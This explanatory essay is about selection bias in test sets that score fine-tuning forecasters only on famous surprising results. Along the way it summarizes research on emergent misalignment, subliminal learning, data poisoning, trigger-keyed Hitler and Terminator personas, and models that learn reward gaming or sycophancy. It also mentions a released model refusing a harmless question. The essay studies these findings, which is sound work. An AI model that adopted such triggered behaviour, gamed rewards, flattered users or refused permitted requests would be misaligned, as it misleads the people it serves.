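# Selection bias in test sets built only from famous surprising fine-tuning results

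## Fine-tuning forecasts and how they are scored

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, usually narrow, dataset. Developers use it to teach a model a skill or a way of behaving, such as working through mathematics or refusing dangerous requests. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, states the working assumption that a model trained on a well-chosen dataset acquires the desired behaviour. This assumption is less secure for generalization, which is how the trained model behaves on inputs unlike its training examples.

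In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that the same fine-tuned model could generalize well to new wordings of a fact but not at all to the reverse order. They invented facts about fictional people, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", wrote thirty paraphrases of each, and fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on them. They then tested it with questions worded differently from the training text. When the training text put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the question also started from the description. Its accuracy was 0.1% when the question started from the name and asked for the description.

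### What a forecast contains

Forecasting a fine-tuning run means stating in advance what it will produce. The forecaster can be a person, a language model or a statistical method. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) lists the inputs as a pretrained model, a dataset and a training algorithm, and limits the forecaster to information available before training or very early in it. The test questions should also be an input, because the same run can look unremarkable or surprising depending on what the model is asked afterwards. In the Hawthorne case, a forecaster would have received the invented facts, the name of the model, the training settings and a set of questions in both directions.

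What comes back is a number or a probability. For the reversed questions, the number might be "accuracy of 40%", and the probability might be "a 90% chance that accuracy exceeds 10%". Researchers have set up forecasts of both sorts:

- *TuneAhead* (2026) covers more than 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs, mostly on a single mid-sized open model, and the forecast is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.
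- Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, showed five language models a task, the current code with its score, a proposed change and the edited lines, and asked for the new score. In one case the change was to add a second model and average the two sets of predictions, which cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. The tasks came from old data-science competitions and not from language-model fine-tuning, but the form of the forecast carries over.
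- Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, asked about spillover, the change in one trait of a model when someone trains or prompts it towards a different trait. If training makes a model claim to be sentient, does it also become more power-seeking? In one version of the task the forecaster answers "increase", "decrease" or "no change" for each pair of traits.

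Training involves chance, so identical settings can lead to substantially different outcomes. It therefore matters whether a forecast is for one run or for an average over several. *TuneAhead* averages each result over three random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead instructs the forecaster to give the median outcome of the single run described, and rules out an average over seeds, a best case or a statement of confidence. A forecaster of single runs has to allow for more chance variation, and some of the forecast error will be noise that nobody could have predicted.

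### Surprising and ordinary results

From here on, a surprising result is one that informed forecasters gave, or would have given, a low probability beforehand. An ordinary result is one they expected, including the result that nothing much changed.

The definition follows a proposal from social science. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argued that researchers should collect expert predictions before a study and compare the result with the average prediction, not only with the hypothesis of no effect. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do in the Hawthorne experiment. Going from no knowledge of an invented composer to 96.7% accuracy is a very large effect, but not a surprising one. The reversed questions showed no effect, and that null result made the paper famous. In The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean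 better science and better advice*, Vivalt makes the general point that a null result can depart from accepted wisdom, but only a record of what people believed beforehand will reveal it.

A result's importance is separate from how surprising it is. Hunter and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a handful of purpose-built training examples undid a model's safety training. Any company that sells fine-tuning has to care about that, whether or not it surprised anyone. A model that develops a fondness for cats harms nobody, but the way it acquired that fondness can be very surprising.

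The definition is awkward to apply because it often depends on the words "or would have given". Researchers rarely write down their expectations first, so most judgements of surprise come from people who already know the result. They can easily overestimate or underestimate how surprising it was. A good explanation makes a result look obvious in hindsight. Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer such an explanation for one of their own odd findings, but add that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalize from a new dataset.

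Whether an outcome is surprising also depends on when it is judged, and this can change from one year to the next. Tianyi Qiu, who ran the project behind *Training model to predict its own generalization*, observes that after seeing a few examples of models turning bad when trained on bad advice, a person can easily guess what will happen with a new kind of bad advice.

### The famous results

Hunter and colleagues write that the research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by the ways in which models generalize. Five results make up the usual evidence:

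- The reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" does not learn to answer "B is A".
- Emergent misalignment: a model fine-tuned only on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly harmful in conversations that have nothing to do with code.
- Subliminal learning: in the description of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a "student" model can pick up a trait such as an obsession with cats from fine-tuning on nothing but number sequences that a cat-obsessed "teacher" model generated.
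- Weird generalization: a small, narrow dataset shifts a model's behaviour far outside its subject, as when Betley and colleagues trained a model on 19th-century names for birds and it began to behave as though it were living in the 19th century.
- Negation neglect: a model trained on text that marks a claim as false fails to take in the denial, which Hunter and colleagues class with the reversal curse as a failure to learn what the training text implies.

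The lists overlap but differ. Shetty's "striking recent examples" are emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and weird generalization. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists emergent misalignment under unexpected generalization, alongside findings that models trained to flatter users, or to game their reward measure, go on to misbehave more widely. A test set needs a rule for which results to include, unlike the introductions, surveys of related work and lecture slides that such lists are written for.

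### From a list to a test set

A list of famous surprising results is appealing as a test because the training has already happened, the outcomes are public, and trying a new forecaster takes little effort. One can describe the dataset, the model and the test questions to a person or a language model, hide the result, and ask what happened. These cases also seem worth predicting, since a forecaster who foresees only what everyone else does is of little use.

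Qiu's project trained language models to predict their own behaviour after fine-tuning, with some success in cases involving bad advice and trivial preferences. Qiu thought these cases were too easy to guess to prove much, and said the bottleneck was the lack of a large enough set of examples that are hard to predict and reproducible on small models.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* built a related test from four high-profile safety papers. It hid everything except each paper's main claim and counted how many of the hidden experiments a language model could propose. A proposal earned credit even if the model expected the opposite result, so the test measures experiment planning rather than forecasting. A surprise-only test set, made up of past experiments chosen because their results were surprising, would also draw on high-profile papers but would score the forecasts themselves.

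### The Brier score

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", averaged over all cases. Lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster gives two events a 10% chance each, and one of them happens:

Suppose a forecast gives each of two events a probability of 0.10, and only one happens. The squared error is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 for the event that happened and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 for the one that did not. The Brier score is the average of the two, (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41.

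A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier (1950) devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. The numbers below use the modern scale of 0 to 1.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their true opinion, and the Brier score has this property. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Its derivative with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *p*), so the forecaster minimizes the expected score by stating *f* = *p*, which gives *p*(1 − *p*). This guarantee depends on *p* being the probability of the event among the cases that the scorer counts.

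### Base rates, calibration and reference classes

The base rate is the share of experiments in a stated population that have a given kind of result. Always forecasting the base rate gives the score to beat. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecaster in the example scored about 0.10, and the difference is a measure of skill.

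This comparison is essential when events are rare. If 5% of narrow fine-tuning runs produced broadly harmful models (an invented figure), a forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 5% every time would score 0.0475. That is much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but it requires no insight into any particular run.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. Checking calibration takes many forecasts at each level of probability, far more than five famous experiments can provide. Good calibration also does not show that a forecaster can tell a dangerous dataset from a harmless one, because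 someone who always answers with the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated.

Numerical forecasts require other scores. Bansal and colleagues plot predicted changes against actual ones, fit a straight line, and report R² and the line's slope. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual outcomes explain, and the slope falls below 1 when a forecaster underestimates large changes. Hunter and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the pairs of traits with larger predicted shifts also have larger measured shifts. A rank correlation of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.2 are on different scales, so comparing results across studies takes some care.

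All of these scores depend on the reference class, which is the population of experiments that a test set is meant to represent. Fine-tuning has several candidates: every run that paying customers order from an AI company, every run that safety researchers carry out, or every run on narrow and harmful data. Emergent misalignment could easily be rare in the first population and common in the last. *TuneAhead* samples everyday instruction-tuning runs. Hunter and colleagues trained models towards each of 24 traits and measured the other 23, excluding a run only if training failed to change the target trait. Unlike the list of famous results, neither collection required an experiment to have a surprising result.

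Suppose a forecaster who has never heard of the five famous results gives each of them a 10% chance. All five happened, so the Brier score is 0.81, more than three times as bad as answering 50% every time. But these results are on the list because informed people would also have given them low probabilities, so someone with an excellent grasp of fine-tuning in general might not have scored much better. It is therefore unclear what we can infer from a poor score on this list about how predictable fine-tuning is.

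## The case for testing forecasters on famous surprises

A good score on a typical batch of fine-tuning runs can be meaningless, although a poor score on the famous results is also hard to interpret. Defenders of a surprise-only test set can argue that ordinary results reward forecasters for predicting that nothing unusual will happen. They can add that the most damaging failures tend to be the ones nobody foresaw, and that one well-supported surprising result is enough to refute a theory that claims to explain all generalization.

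### Forecasters who never predict anything unusual

Testing forecasters mostly on ordinary results can make them look more skilled than they are, a problem weather forecasters encountered in 1884. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains, and claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, recounts that a critic called Gilbert replied that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

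| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes (55%), while a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have missed them all. The constant forecast still has higher total accuracy because Finley's 72 false alarms outnumber his 28 hits. Accuracy on the 51 tornado cases alone is closer to what people living in those regions would want to know.

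The equivalent in fine-tuning is to always forecast that the model will learn its task and otherwise stay the same. If most runs have ordinary results, this forecast will usually be right. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, even a perfect forecaster would beat the constant forecast's Brier score by less than 0.05, so skill at predicting the rare cases barely changes the average score.

However, Finley's record also shows that scoring only the rare cases can reward a forecaster with no skill. A forecaster who announced a tornado every time would have caught all 51 and beaten Finley, who caught 28. To see that Finley had some skill, we also need the cases where no tornado occurred. The odds that Finley had forecast a tornado were 28 to 23 when one occurred and 72 to 2,680 when none did. Stephenson divides the first by the second and gets an odds ratio of about 45, where random guessing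 would give about 1.

The famous fine-tuning results are a little harder to game than the tornado example, because a forecaster who always expects narrow training to have sweeping effects will be right about emergent misalignment but wrong about the reversal curse. But a forecaster could still do well by always predicting the opposite of what informed people expect. The argument for testing forecasters on surprises is a good reason to include many surprising results in a test set, but it doesn't justify leaving out ordinary ones.

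### Small datasets with broad effects

Many of the best candidates for hard cases come from the weird generalization experiments that Betley and colleagues published in December 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small datasets with a narrow subject, and then asked it about other things:

- **Bird names.** The dataset behind the 19th-century behaviour had only 208 examples, each a request for a bird species answered with an obsolete name. After three passes through the data, the model cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.
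- **Hitler's biography.** The dataset had 90 personal details that match Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner. Each is harmless on its own and fits many other people. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In another version, the researchers gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary helpful answers, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when the format appeared.
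- **The Terminator.** The dataset showed the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When the prompt put the year at 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous Terminator's goals instead. No training example had included that trigger.

Betley and colleagues describe such behaviour as "hard to predict from the training set alone". Their explanation of the bird result helps show why. A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only archaic bird names, so the training data favour a 19th-century persona. But the data fit equally well with an assistant that has this persona only when the subject is birds. The outcome therefore depends on the prior, meaning which of the two was more probable for the model before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's pretraining text had many 19th-century speakers and none who spoke that way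 only about birds. To predict the result, a forecaster has to know something about the model that isn't in the 208 examples.

Chance also limits what forecasters can predict. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to act as different US presidents in response to strings of digits, with the president's number hidden at a fixed position, and tested it on presidents missing from the training data. The model succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In the successful runs, accuracy rose from the level of random guessing to perfect during the second pass through the training data, with no corresponding sudden change in the training loss (the error that training reduces). Even someone who understood the dataset completely could have given only a probability of success for any one run.

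Betley and colleagues offer no general theory for predicting these effects and think one may be difficult to find. They treat emergent misalignment as a special case and point to methods that predict it from a dataset without fine-tuning on that data. Their doubt is therefore about forecasting new kinds of generalization, and forecasts of known kinds may still succeed.

### The search for cases that are hard enough

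Qiu's project, part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, shows how much researchers want such cases and how hard they are to collect. The aim was a model that could answer questions as it would after fine-tuning, without anyone having to fine-tune it. A cheap way to attempt this is to put some training examples in the prompt and then ask the test question. It works badly when the question is unlike the examples. Emergent misalignment, for instance, appears after fine-tuning but not when the model merely sees the same examples in a prompt. Qiu's group trained the model to close this gap:

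1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on one domain, such as bad career advice.
2. They asked the copy a question from another domain, such as how much to invest, and recorded its answer. In their illustration, the copy recommends putting everything into the stock market.
3. They showed the original model some of the career examples, asked it the investment question, and trained it towards the copy's answer.

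For the first experiments, the group split 100 domains of advice into two halves of 50. It used the 2,500 pairs within the first half for training and the other 7,500, each with at least one new domain, for testing. A language model rated the predicted and actual answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100, and the forecast error was the typical gap between the two ratings.

With a model of 4 billion parameters, the method beat every baseline, including forecasts from the averages of real fine-tuning results. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, it did worse than those averages, and the forecasts from one of them were almost perfect even though it ignored the training domain. The small model's ratings depended on the question and hardly at all on the fine-tuning, so there was almost no effect to forecast. As in the case Finley's critic described, a test made of such runs gives top marks to someone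 who believes that training has no effect.

Because the advice cases were easy to guess, the group moved to trivial beliefs and preferences, such as favourite dinners and dream jobs. The method also did well here, on a model with 14 billion parameters, but the connections were still fairly easy to guess. For example, a model that learned to give "artist" as its dream job also gave creative activities as its way of handling stress.

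The trained forecaster can miss results that a person would find easy to predict. For example, the group fine-tuned a model to use the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Russia, such as Danzig, then asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive. The fine-tuned model named Poland and Germany. A person who knows the history of the Second World War could have predicted these answers. The forecaster, which was trained on quite different domains, predicted Belgium and Montenegro.

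The group then looked for behaviour that people could not predict. They tried nine cases from the weird generalization work, 50 pairs of reversal-curse domains, 50 historical figures, ten broad personas such as "Victorian", and 25 traits across four kinds of problem. They found nothing that met their standard in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They had limited time, and they suspected that their models were too small, since Betley and colleagues had used much larger ones.

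This failure is some evidence of how common surprises are, which the famous list cannot provide. The group chose promising candidates and still found none, so surprises may be uncommon in small models, or they may require the right training recipe. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found such a recipe for the bird names. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 600 archaic-name examples in which the user was called Michael. Afterwards, only 8.1% of its answers to Michael showed a 19th-century persona. When they added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received bird names still in use today, the figure rose to 71.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 77.3%. Size therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and it may be possible to build the set of hard cases that Qiu wanted for small models.

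Hard cases also get easier with time. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. After they rescaled the percentages, the rates for any two subjects fell close to a straight line that was roughly the same across models. When they used the line to predict the unsafe rates of a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67. This is only a partial forecast, because it requires the unsafe rate in the trained subject, which nobody can measure before training. But it makes a famous surprise more predictable. Findings like this will keep making a fixed list of surprises easier, even if forecasters get no better at anticipating new ones.

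Qiu's group proposed a way to generate new surprises on demand. They would measure surprise as the gap between a model's answers with the examples in its prompt and its answers after fine-tuning on them, and repeatedly choose the dataset with the largest gap. They could search using Gibbs sampling, which changes one part of a dataset at a time. They expected the search to take only a roughly constant multiple of the time to train on the chosen dataset.

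They suggested this as an efficient source of training material. It is also attractive for testing, because cases would be chosen by a stated rule rather than by fame. But the gap measures what surprises an untrained model, so emergent misalignment would still count as very surprising long after people had learned to expect it. A search for the largest gap will also tend to pick up runs where the gap is large by chance, so researchers would need to repeat each case with new seeds before using it to score a forecaster.

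### The cost of missing a surprise

A developer who correctly expects a fine-tuning run to cause harm can change the data, cancel the run or use inoculation prompting, which means adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model does not learn to do it unasked. Betley and colleagues note that inoculation prompting works only if the developer knows which behaviour to guard against. The harms that get through will therefore mostly be those nobody expected. On this view, average accuracy over all runs is the wrong target, because it gives a missed disaster the same weight as a small error about a harmless run.

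Some of the famous results are alarming. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can claim that humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a mature science of alignment that can predict when and why an intervention may cause misaligned behaviour.

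Reading the training data may not help a developer foresee such a result. For *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed every answer that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. The remaining sequences looked innocent, but training on them could still make another model misaligned.

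Tornado forecasting supports the premise about relative harm because, as Stephenson observes, failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm. A user's losses therefore depend more on the hit rate. But false alarms also do harm. In 1887 the Army stopped forecasting tornadoes because, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, officials believed that the forecasts would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. A fine-tuning forecaster who predicts a surprise from every narrow dataset would soon lose developers' attention too. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that a forecaster who always predicts calamity will score well if scoring takes place only after calamities. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) raises the same objection to recent tests of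 AI weather models.

A more basic difficulty is that fame is a poor guide to how much harm a failure does. Some of the failures that reach users are mundane. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that a released Claude model refused a harmless question about buying some computer code, apparently because of the financial vocabulary, and that a GPT model answered a vague question with code, apparently because the word "if" kept appearing. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* cites work in which training models to be warmer made them sycophantic and substantially more prone to error. These side effects may well do a company more harm than a model that acts as if it is living in the 19th century. If harm is the reason for concentrating on certain cases, the score should weight cases by harm, which can be done without discarding the rest.

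### One counterexample against a general theory

The argument about theories is the only one of the three that holds regardless of how the case became known. If a theory rules out a result and the result occurs, the theory is wrong or incomplete, even if researchers searched for the result or a journal published it because it was odd.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison, though one might reasonably expect it only to weaken the poison or leave it unchanged. They saw this with bird names, number sequences, examples of cheating on tasks, and a small image classifier. Their explanation is that the clean examples teach the model to connect the unwanted trait with the trigger, such as the name Michael, and not with the task in general. A safety check that assumes clean examples never strengthen the poison is therefore unsound,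 even if that assumption holds for most datasets.

The search for surprises does matter in one respect, because anyone who tries enough experiments will eventually get a strange result by chance. The counterexample therefore has to hold up when the experiment is repeated. Clarke and colleagues averaged most of their results over at least three seeds and repeated the bird-name experiment on a second model.

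Theories of generalization are also rarely definite enough to refute cleanly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on insecure code should make the Assistant more malicious in general, and the same reasoning can be applied to the bird names.

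Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that seems to contradict the theory, such as a model that answers "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrects itself. They attribute this to the underlying model's limited ability to portray the character. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any strange behaviour to a poor portrayal. A surprising result is a much better test if the theory's supporters have said beforehand what they expect.

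Subliminal learning looks like a harder case for the theory, since it is difficult to see what a list of random-looking numbers reveals about its author's character. But a counterexample counts most against a theory presented as complete, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete theirs is.

Counterexamples don't have to come from famous papers either. Hunter and colleagues, who did not select their experiments for surprise, found that two ways of training a model towards the same trait had different effects on its other traits. They think this challenges the strong form of the persona theory.

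A counterexample cannot show how often an effect occurs. Clarke and colleagues' experiments show that clean data can strengthen poisoned data, but not whether this happens in half of all mixed datasets or in one in a million. A theory that fails on all five famous results is incomplete, but it might still give good forecasts for nearly every run a developer carries out.

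## The objection that a surprise-only test set misstates predictability

Measuring how predictable fine-tuning is requires counting successful forecasts as well as failures, and a surprise-only test set leaves out most of the runs in which a forecast could have succeeded. Hunter and colleagues list several of the famous results and take them to suggest that "our ability to predict generalization is lacking". The list is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may well be true. Researchers who correctly predicted 99% of their runs would still collect striking failures from the other 1%, and their list would grow as they did more runs.

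The objection has four steps:

1. Predictability is a fact about a whole reference class of runs.
2. A score on a sample of those runs estimates this fact only if a run's result had no influence on whether the run entered the sample, or if the scorer knows how large the influence was and corrects for it.
3. Runs enter a surprise-only set because of their results, and nobody knows how many ordinary runs stayed out.
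4. A given score on the set is therefore compatible with fine-tuning being almost entirely predictable, and also with its being hardly predictable at all.

### A thousand runs and three forecasters

Suppose that researchers carry out 1,000 fine-tuning runs after a panel of informed people has written down what it expects from each. In 50 of the runs, the result is one that the panel thought very unlikely. Three forecasters who are not on the panel state, for each run, the probability of such a surprising result:

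- A knows the base rate and nothing else, and says 5% for every run.
- B can recognize a risky group of datasets. B says 40% for 100 runs, of which 40 turn out to be surprising, and 1.1% for the other 900, of which 10 do.
- C says 90% for every run.

| Forecaster | Brier score on all 1,000 runs | Brier score on the 50 surprises |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.01 |

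B ranks first and C a distant last when the forecasters are scored on all the runs. On the 50 surprises alone, C ranks first, because the test set leaves out the 950 runs where C gave the same warning and nothing unusual happened.

B's score on the surprises is also misleading by itself. It averages 40 squared errors of 0.36 and 10 of about 0.98. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25 on the same runs and would seem to know far more than B, even though B is perfectly calibrated and has identified a group with a tenth of the runs and four fifths of the surprises.

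The example also shows why the fourth step of the argument holds. A scores 0.90 on the 50 surprises however many ordinary runs there were, so that score alone can't show how A would do on all the runs. If the researchers had carried out only 60 runs, A's score on all of them would have been 0.75, which is terrible. If they had carried out 100,000, it would have been 0.003.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a real collection with a similar structure. Each case combines a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure such as sycophancy, and the forecaster gives the probability that training on the dataset will meaningfully increase the failure. Training did so in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%, so a forecaster who always says "no" is right 78% of the time. One of their baselines, a forecaster who always says "yes" with complete certainty, has a Brier score of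 0.78 on the full set but would have a perfect score of 0 on the 95 positive cases alone.

### Choosing by outcome, by error or by fame

The word "surprising" covers several ways of choosing cases, and they distort the score differently.

Someone who chooses by outcome might collect every run in which the model became broadly harmful. This rule does not depend on anyone's forecast, but it raises the base rate from perhaps 5% to 100%, so calibrated forecasters appear to underestimate the risk and alarmists appear accurate. If the collector takes all the harmful runs, or a random sample of them, the share that a forecaster flagged is still an unbiased estimate of how often that forecaster flags harmful runs. In the example, B put 40 of the 50 surprises in the risky group, and selecting by outcome does not bias that share.

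Choosing by error means keeping the runs that a particular panel of forecasters got wrong, so that panel scores badly by construction, however skilled it is. If a run qualifies only when the panel gave its result a probability below 10%, the panel's squared error is above 0.81 in every case, and its Brier score on the set must be worse than 0.81. Even a calibrated panel that gives a 5% chance to each of 1,000 results should expect about 50 of them to happen, and if none did, its forecasts would have been too high. We therefore need the total number of forecasts to know whether a panel was surprised too often.

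People who build tests for language models have run into this effect repeatedly, because they often remove questions that an existing model can answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges and wanted to remove those that could be answered from the four options alone. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, eight times in shuffled order, and dropped any question for which it picked the right option at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku picked the right option 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions. Because the filter lowered Haiku's score, that score is very little evidence of how much the options give away.

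The effect spreads to forecasters who resemble the group. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn, then ranked all the models on what was left. Models dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, except for the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Other models' scores also fell. On one test where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the harshest filter. The ranking also changed from one filter to another, so even comparisons between two models not involved in the filtering were unreliable.

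A surprise-only test set can put people at a disadvantage when their predictions are compared with a language model's, because the fine-tuning results in it became famous largely by surprising human researchers. A language model could beat researchers on these cases simply because it makes different mistakes, even if it makes more of them overall. A fair comparison would need cases chosen without regard to whether either side predicted them correctly.

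*Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known test of academic knowledge, shows how easily a reader can mistake the effect of a selection rule for a finding. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each question on leading models before experts reviewed it, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. This was sensible, since models already scored over 90% on older tests and a new one needed room for improvement. But they also describe the leading models' low scores as highlighting a significant gap between those models and human experts. There may have been such a gap, but the models of that time scored low partly because of how the questions were selected.

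Choosing cases by error also tends to collect faulty ones. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Phang and colleagues likewise found that stronger filters favoured questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on. In fine-tuning, the corresponding case is a run whose strange result came from a lucky seed or a flawed measurement, so the forecasters were marked wrong only because the reported result was wrong.

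Choosing by fame combines the other two rules with other factors. A result may become famous because it was unexpected, but also because it was frightening or funny, because a well-known group published it, or because it is easy to explain in a sentence. Journals also have their own preferences. Other researchers can apply a stated rule to new runs and measure its effect, but they can't do this with fame because nobody knows how likely any given run was to end up on the list.

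Choosing famous cases can also make a test too easy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in tests that researchers build from old news articles. News articles report what happened and rarely mention what everyone correctly expected not to happen. Writing questions from these articles produces ones that nobody would have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such collection, because the questions contained clues to the answers.

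Hardly anyone would think to ask whether a model trained on old names for birds will cite the telegraph as a recent invention unless they already knew that the answer was yes. A forecaster can therefore do well on this question by noticing how peculiar it is, and a recent language model may have been trained on the paper that reports the result. A test set of famous results can make fine-tuning look either more or less predictable than it is, and it is hard to say in advance which effect will be larger.

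### The forecaster's dilemma

C's victory does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Lerch and colleagues call the general problem the "forecaster's dilemma". If people examine forecasts only after something extreme has happened, skilful forecasters look bad and exaggerators look good. They demonstrate this in a simulation with single-number forecasts.

Each of 10,000 observations is the sum of two random parts. A well-informed forecaster can know the first part, which has a variance of 1/3. The second, with a variance of 2/3, is pure chance. The "perfect" forecast is the knowable part, the best anyone can do. The "unconditional" forecast is always 0, the long-run average. The "extremist" forecast adds a deliberate, constant error of 2.5 to the knowable part. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

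| Forecast | All observations | Highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecast's across all the observations, but smaller than the perfect forecast's on the highest 5%. This happens because an observation usually needs luck to reach the top 5%, and on average only a third of its value comes from the knowable part. When the observation is 2.1, for example, the perfect forecast averages 0.7 and falls short by 1.4, while the extremist forecast averages 3.2 and overshoots by 1.1. The extremist has no insight into which observations will be high, but the constant error happens to offset the luck in the selected observations. The same is probably true of strange fine-tuning results, which may be strange partly because of the dataset and partly by chance.

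Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real economic forecasts. They compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters could change over time forecast both best. When they looked only at the quarters with the lowest growth, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with fixed parameters ranked first for growth. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation less accurately for the current quarter than for four quarters ahead. It is implausible that the models were really more accurate further ahead, and over the whole period they generally were not.

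The error here comes from grouping cases by outcome. Grouping them by forecast is sound, as Tichy (2023) shows with supermarket sales in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. Tichy assumes that each product's forecast equals its true average daily sales and that actual sales vary around that average by chance. Products with a forecast of about 5 then sell 5 on average. But the products that sold nothing on a given day all had forecasts above zero, so the forecaster seems to have been too optimistic about them. The day's best sellers mostly had forecasts below their sales, so the forecaster seems to have been too pessimistic about those, even though the forecasts in both groups were right.

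If forecasts are calibrated, the question of what happened given a particular forecast has a fixed right answer, but the answer to what the forecast was given what happened depends on everything else in the population. In Tichy's example, selling ten cars in a day would probably be a small luxury dealer's best day in a decade, and therefore far above the forecast, while selling ten bottles of orange juice would probably disappoint a supermarket.

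We can group B's forecasts in the same two ways, by forecast and by outcome. Of the 100 runs to which B gave a 40% chance of being surprising, 40 were, and of the 900 to which B gave 1.1%, 10 were, so B has no bias. But B's average forecast for the 50 surprising runs was only 32%, so B seems to have badly underestimated them. For the 950 ordinary runs it was 3.6%, so B seems to have slightly overestimated the chance of surprise.

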